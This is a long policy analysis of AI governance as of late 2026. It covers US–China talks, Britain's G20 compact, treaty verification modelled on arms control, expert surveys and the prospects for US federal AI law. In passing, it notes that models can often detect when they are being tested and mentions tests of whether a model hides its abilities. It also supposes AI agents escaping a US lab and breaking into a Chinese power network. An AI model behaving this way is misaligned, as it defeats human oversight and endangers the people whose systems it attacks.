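| General aim | Stay ahead, with "moderate" regulation | Keep AI under human control |

The dispute over terminology is minor, but it shows that the two governments can describe the same meeting differently. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's polite reply, which neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the new term.

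The United States has not agreed to slow AI development. Trump said after the September summit that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open its AI to China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. In November Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations. But at the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", which is compatible with wanting safety regulations only if each country writes its own.

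China's published accounts contain no limits on its developers, no restrictions on releasing model weights and no offer to admit inspectors. China's call for human control is broader than anything the US government has put in writing, but it does not commit anyone to a particular action.

Bessent said that the military understanding would not affect competition between the two countries, and he blamed Chinese models for AI-based cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was easier to advance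 than AI or chip controls and that early results there could build trust.

### Britain's plan for a Manchester compact

Britain will lead the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at their summit on November 27 and 28 that year. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he first described Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement. In February 2025, however, under an earlier prime minister, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

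10 Downing Street describes the compact's four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage risks.
4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

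Negotiators could turn the second and third into duties with deadlines. Large American developers already have to report some incidents under California and EU law, so an international version would add relatively little to their burden. The first is much harder to check, because models can often detect when they are being tested. The fourth combines a broad hope with the specific problem of misuse, which needs its own rules.

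G20 declarations have no legal force, and the group normally works by consensus. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The other members could go ahead without it, as they did in November 2025, when they adopted a declaration at a Johannesburg summit that the United States boycotted. But a compact without the country where most leading developers are based would leave out most of the systems it is meant to cover.

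Britain intends to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In the meantime, AISI has no legal right to examine a model, so Britain could not guarantee its own third guardrail even if other countries accepted the compact. A short law giving the institute that right would make the British proposal more credible, and Britain would not have to wait for Manchester before passing it.

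### The EU, the UN and the testing institutes

The EU is a G20 member in its own right and, unlike Britain, can offer negotiators binding rules that are already in force. But its AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national-security purposes, so the Act is not a model for limits on armed forces.

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it too leaves out national defence. China took no part in drafting it.

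The UN includes the countries that smaller meetings leave out. In August 2025 its General Assembly created two bodies on AI, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments. They can establish common facts, and poorer states can use them to ask for a share of AI's benefits, but neither can order a developer to do anything. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them.

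National testing institutes could do the technical work that any agreement would need. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of them in November 2024, without China. Its members can run the same test on the same model and compare results, so that a limit would mean the same thing in each country. Britain's institute, AISI, plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The American institute's budget is about $10 million a year, around an eighth of AISI's, according to WSOC-TV.

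Scientists have worked with China outside that network. The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office, as well as people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, all contributing in a personal capacity. In it, Bengio and colleagues argue that governments can agree on safety research and share much of what they learn without giving up much competitive advantage. This is convincing for tests of whether a model hides its abilities, but less so for research that makes AI agents more reliable, since unreliability is one of the main things limiting their sales.

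### What a binding treaty would need

A treaty that limits AI development would need a defined limit, declarations of what each state has, a way to verify them, a response to violations and terms for admitting other states. Arms control offers two models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has none.

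| Element | Nuclear treaty | Biological convention | What an AI treaty could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Five recognised nuclear powers; no weapons for other members | No germs or toxins without a peaceful purpose | A maximum size for training runs, or a list of banned abilities |
| Declarations | Members without nuclear weapons report their nuclear material | Yearly reports, which many members don't submit | Large data centres, chips and training runs |
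| Verification | Measurements, cameras, seals and inspections | No standing system | Permanent monitoring on site, plus each state's own intelligence |
| Response to a breach | Referral to the Security Council | Complaint to the Security Council | Steps agreed in advance, taken within weeks |
| Other states | May join without weapons and get help with civilian nuclear power | May join on equal terms | Same limits, with access to safe models or chips |

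The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount barely changes because it depends on physics. The amount of computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, so an AI treaty would need a quick way to revise its computing limit. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, lets its members vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention avoids the problem by banning a purpose instead of a quantity, but purposes are easier to disguise than quantities.

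Timing makes verification harder for AI than for missiles. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Suppose an AI treaty copied that number, and a state with 40 declared data centres carried out a banned training run in one of them. If inspectors never visited the same centre twice in a year, they would have a 45% chance of visiting that centre during the year. But if the run lasted three months, they would make only four or five visits in that time and have about an 11% chance of arriving before it ended. Inspectors would therefore also need permanent monitoring devices, most of which are still prototypes.

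Inspectors can also miss what a state does not declare. Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme while the IAEA was checking its declared sites, and the world learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider access, including to undeclared sites. The biological convention has fared worse. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly expanded its own germ-weapons programme, as Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiations on inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States argued that they would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies would also worry about exposing secrets if inspectors came near their model weights.

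Inspectors could adapt methods from nuclear inspections to verify a limit on training AI, because satellites can help find the large data centres involved. But a limit on the use of finished models would be about as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention.

A response to a treaty violation has to come before the violator gets what it wanted. This failed with North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declaration and three years after it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI developer could train several generations of models in a fraction of that time. The nuclear treaty also lets a member leave with three months' notice, about as long as one training run. An AI treaty would need a longer notice period and penalties that begin without a Security Council vote, such as all other members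 suspending chip sales to the violator.

The United States and China could start alone, since most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, but a lasting limit would have to cover other countries before developers moved to them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty attracted nearly every country by offering help with civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

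### Do agreements bind only the honest?

The Soviet programme is the best evidence for the objection that agreements restrain only those who keep them. A democracy with a free press and independent courts would find it hard to hide a banned data centre, while a secretive state might hide one for years. The objection is sound for a limit on training until verification improves. In the example at the start, a state should race if it doubts that its rival will hold back, and a signed agreement alone would do little to remove that doubt.

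The objection is much weaker against incident warnings, because a state can benefit from them without trusting its rival. Suppose AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company's network. China might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick warning that identified the agents and explained how to block them would help China protect the network and help the United States avoid a conflict.

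The United States and the Soviet Union made agreements like this during the Cold War, without having to give up weapons or admit inspectors. They set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that could lead to a nuclear explosion or nuclear war.

A dishonest government could misuse a warning channel by passing off a deliberate attack as an accident. The receiving state should therefore judge a warning by the technical details in it. A message listing the servers and stolen keys used in the attack helps the victim block it, which a government that attacked on purpose would rarely want.

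A communication channel also does little in a crisis if officials show anger by refusing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart.

A more awkward objection is that warnings could weaken the case for restraint by making racing less frightening. Under the invented scores, if warnings cut the chance of disaster by a quarter, two racing states would get 0.5 each instead of 0 without slowing down. A state would then need to be about 83% sure of its rival's restraint before restraining itself, up from 50%. The exact figures mean little, but the direction is plausible, and governments could come to treat a hotline as a substitute for limits. That is a reason to keep negotiating about limits, but not to refuse warnings, since a state that refused them would accept a higher risk now in the hope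 of a treaty that may never come.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the Miami summit in December. There, they could make the September channel useful by defining what counts as an incident, naming officials who will answer at any hour, and listing the technical data a warning must contain. They could also put the military understanding in writing. None of this would require either country to delay a training run.

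## Which measures do experts expect to work, and which could become law?

While international limits are still under discussion, governments have to choose among domestic measures. Hardly any of these have been in place long enough for anyone to measure their effects, so the choice depends largely on expert judgement and on what legislatures will pass.

### What 24 experts told RAND

The most direct comparison of the options is RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), in which 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see how the others answered and why, and then answer again. This lets them correct a misunderstanding or adopt a good argument without one senior person dominating a meeting.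 The panel completed three rounds online in January and February 2025, and RAND published the results in March 2026.

The experts judged how desirable and how feasible each measure was. A measure is desirable if it would do more good than harm once adopted, and feasible if someone could realistically adopt it and make it work. An expert might believe compulsory audits would prevent disasters but rate them barely feasible because Congress won't pass them or there are too few auditors.

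The panel rated most categories as uncertain in both effectiveness and feasibility, and by the last round it had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them. The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on actors were the least promising.

Politics probably explains much of this order. The panel thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Companies and private bodies can write voluntary standards or pay people to report flaws without Congress, but a government has to impose the three measures at the bottom. Voluntary standards are also easier to correct, because companies can drop one that tests the wrong thing, while a bad legal standard binds everyone until legislators change it.

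Suppose a university researcher finds a way to make a model help with a dangerous virus. Testing the method may break the developer's terms of use, so a researcher who reports it could lose their account or be sued. Two incentives could encourage disclosure. A legal safe harbour would protect people who test in good faith and report what they find, and a bounty would pay them. Romanosky and colleagues recommend safe harbours and well-structured disclosure programmes as improvements possible in the near term.

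Such incentives would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because no outside researcher could see OpenAI's internal test.

### How much the ranking can tell legislators

On a panel of 24, one changed answer moves a result by about four percentage points. All the experts were based in the United States, where federal AI bills have repeatedly stalled. Europeans, who already live under a binding AI Act, might have judged compulsory measures more feasible. Scepticism grew over the three rounds, but people who see each other's answers tend to converge, so the later rounds don't independently confirm the first.

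The timing matters more, because President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in the same January, which probably lowered expectations of federal rules. The panel also finished before California and New York passed their frontier AI laws and well before the Hugging Face attack.

Romanosky and colleagues concluded that progress might depend on states and voluntary action, which describes the following two years quite well. Congress has so far passed no comprehensive law. But compulsory measures now look more feasible than their ranking suggests. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would make large developers hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). No American law yet requires such an audit, so the panel may still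 prove right.

The study is therefore better evidence of what seemed politically possible in early 2025 than of what would prevent a catastrophe. A legislator who has enough votes for mandatory audits shouldn't drop the proposal because this panel thought it would never pass.

### Later surveys of experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a larger Delphi study, surveyed 272 experts from around the world in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the risks if governments and companies added no new AI-specific precautions. With "pragmatic" precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous AI capabilities, and weapons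 and cyberattacks.

These experts expected precautions to help, but not to be enough. They held general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, most responsible for acting. The estimates don't show which precautions would help most.

Such estimates depend heavily on who is asked and how. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050. The experts gave such an event, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031, which implies a roughly 16% chance of one by then. Saeri's panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone over a similar period, with a far higher threshold for deaths. Part of the gap may be because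 Saeri and colleagues also counted intangible harm, such as damage to democracy. They caution that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

The median expert in the institute's survey also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because both were already on the market. The 50% estimate seems higher than the RAND panel's view of restrictions would suggest, but the questions differ, since the European Commission or a US department might restrict a release without a new act of Congress.

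### What voters say they want

A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans (cited in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Those respondents could have been worried about jobs or children's chatbots as easily as about bioweapons.

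Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said 81% of voters wanted candidates who "support AI safety". Few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety, so a question that mentions a drawback is more informative. Wiblin, a podcaster who favours strict rules, cites a finding that four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. Support might still fall if people learned how long the delay would be or what they would lose by it.

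Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cited an exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Because the wording combines AI with data centres, someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills would give the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of AI. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that local complaints mattered a good deal. Politicians could respond to much of this anger with rules on electricity and land without addressing catastrophic risk.

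### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027. Lau and colleagues give their margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority block a vote. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The table assumes that every member votes and no Democrat defects.

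| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Seats in the Democratic majority | At least 259 | 56 |
| Votes needed to pass a bill | 218 | 60 |
| Republicans needed to pass it | None | 4 |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed to override | Up to 31 | 11 |

Finding four Republican senators looks possible. Wiblin says Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have already pushed for action on AI. WFTV reported that Ted Cruz, who has led attempts to block state AI laws, said he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". Eleven would be a quarter of Senate Republicans, and they would have to vote against a president of their own party.

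Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. McQue (2026) reports in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* that Trump's main argument against regulation is that it could make the United States lose its lead over China.

The Trump administration has opposed even fairly light rules. A 2026 bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House told the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Senator Bernie Sanders still thinks Trump might be persuadable, because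 he "changes his mind every day".

Congress also has to settle how its committees will handle AI legislation. The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of them had reached the House floor. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI to avoid this problem, but several incoming committee leaders have lobbied against losing control of the subject.

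### The defence bill as a way around a veto

Legislators attach other measures to the annual defence bill because a president finds it harder to veto a bill that the government needs. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last committee chairman whose approval was still needed agreed on December 3, 2026, to include three bills that would restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Both chambers still had to pass the final package.

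Adding measures to the defence bill can fail, and opponents of regulation can try it too. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got a similar chip measure removed from the bill. That November, Trump urged Republicans to use the bill to stop states from regulating AI, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), but that attempt also failed.

The president could veto the defence bill. Trump vetoed that year's bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet platforms from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Members who would not defy a president over AI alone might do so to protect military pay.

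The new Congress will probably not finish its first defence bill until late 2027. Government funding bills may offer an earlier opportunity, and Wiblin suggests using one to expand CAISI, the federal testing centre. Committees can also hold hearings and make company staff testify under oath without passing a law. Their testimony could provide some of the evidence about internal AI research that governments now lack.

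The measures most likely to become law are those that Trump's argument about China supports, most clearly chip controls. A duty to protect model weights from foreign spies would fit the same argument, and Wiblin expects both parties to support it. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches, but sees signs that each might attract enough votes to override a veto. Democratic Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. A ban on superintelligence has little chance while Trump is president because it would contradict his wish to stay ahead.

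### Would federal law set a ceiling or a floor?

Any federal law on frontier AI has to settle what happens to state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot cancel state laws by himself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's main attempts to override state laws was a statute.

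Congress does have that power, called preemption, and the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on catastrophic risk, would use it. As introduced in July 2026, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI.

On November 19, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, published an outline that would replace this ceiling with a minimum standard. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law, which would override weaker ones. By late November, her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to her changes, and she had not released the full text.

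Suppose the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, and California then adopted the 48-hour deadline its officials recommend. The July version would block California's deadline, while the November version would allow it because 48 hours is stricter. But another state might set a 48-hour deadline only for incidents that injure someone. That law would have a shorter deadline than the federal law but cover fewer incidents, so a court or agency would need a rule for deciding which law protects people more.

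### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a single federal rule point to the number of state bills. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Republican Representative Erin Houchin warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the country fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue and that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

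We can learn little about frontier safety from these figures, because most of the state bills concern other matters, such as deepfakes or biased decisions. Only a few states have frontier safety laws, and these impose similar duties. For example, a company that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour limit also meets California's ordinary 15-day limit.

A better reason for a national law is that the federal government can test models against classified knowledge of weapons, and states cannot. A pandemic that began in a state without rules would also spread to other states. The June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, about ten times its present budget. However, Congress could provide all of this without overriding any state laws.

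### The case for letting states experiment

Nobody knows which rules work best, and differences between state laws can provide evidence. If New York's 72-hour reports are as accurate as California's 15-day reports, Congress will have a good reason to choose the shorter deadline. States have also acted while Congress has not. In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze on state laws in the House draft, warning that technology companies would use it in court to get state protections struck down.

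State experiments with AI rules can show whether a reporting rule is practical, but catastrophes are too rare to show which state's rules prevent them. A state's rules also affect people outside it. If California law leads a developer to change how it trains a model, the developer will usually sell the same model everywhere, so California's legislators partly set the rules for people who can't vote for them.

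A federal floor would answer most of these points by protecting people in states without their own laws while still letting other states go further. It would face political opposition because many companies and the White House want federal law to replace state rules, and a floor would add federal duties while leaving stricter state ones in place. In its March framework, the administration asked Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposed a new federal AI regulator (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Trump is therefore more likely to sign a ceiling, though a Democratic House is more likely to pass a floor.

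The June draft contained a possible compromise, a ceiling on state rules that would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. But if AI research speeds up as much as some researchers expect, those three years may be when states most need to act. If no version becomes law, states keep their current powers, which is better for safety than a weak federal law that takes them away.

### Does regulation protect the largest companies?

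Some critics say rules for AI developers would protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. Suppose a safety plan, regular audits and a team to handle incidents cost $10 million a year. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.05%. For a start-up with $50 million, it is 20%, which might be enough to discourage investors. Large companies can also afford lobbyists, who may ask for rules that their employers already follow.

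The usual reply is that the heaviest duties apply only to large companies. In the June draft, they covered frontier-model developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among them. A company at the threshold would pay 2% of its revenue, while the start-up would pay nothing. Large companies also oppose some rules. CCIA, which represents technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it.

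This reply works well for safety plans and audits, but less well for measures that apply regardless of revenue. A restriction on open-weight models would hurt a start-up that builds its product on one, even if the start-up earns very little. A cap on training could stop a newcomer from catching up with companies that trained their best models before the cap.

Raising a revenue threshold protects more competitors but leaves more small laboratories unsupervised. A federal law could give smaller frontier developers lighter duties instead of exempting them, as California does. It could also phase in compulsory audits as revenue grows, so companies have less reason to stay just below the threshold.
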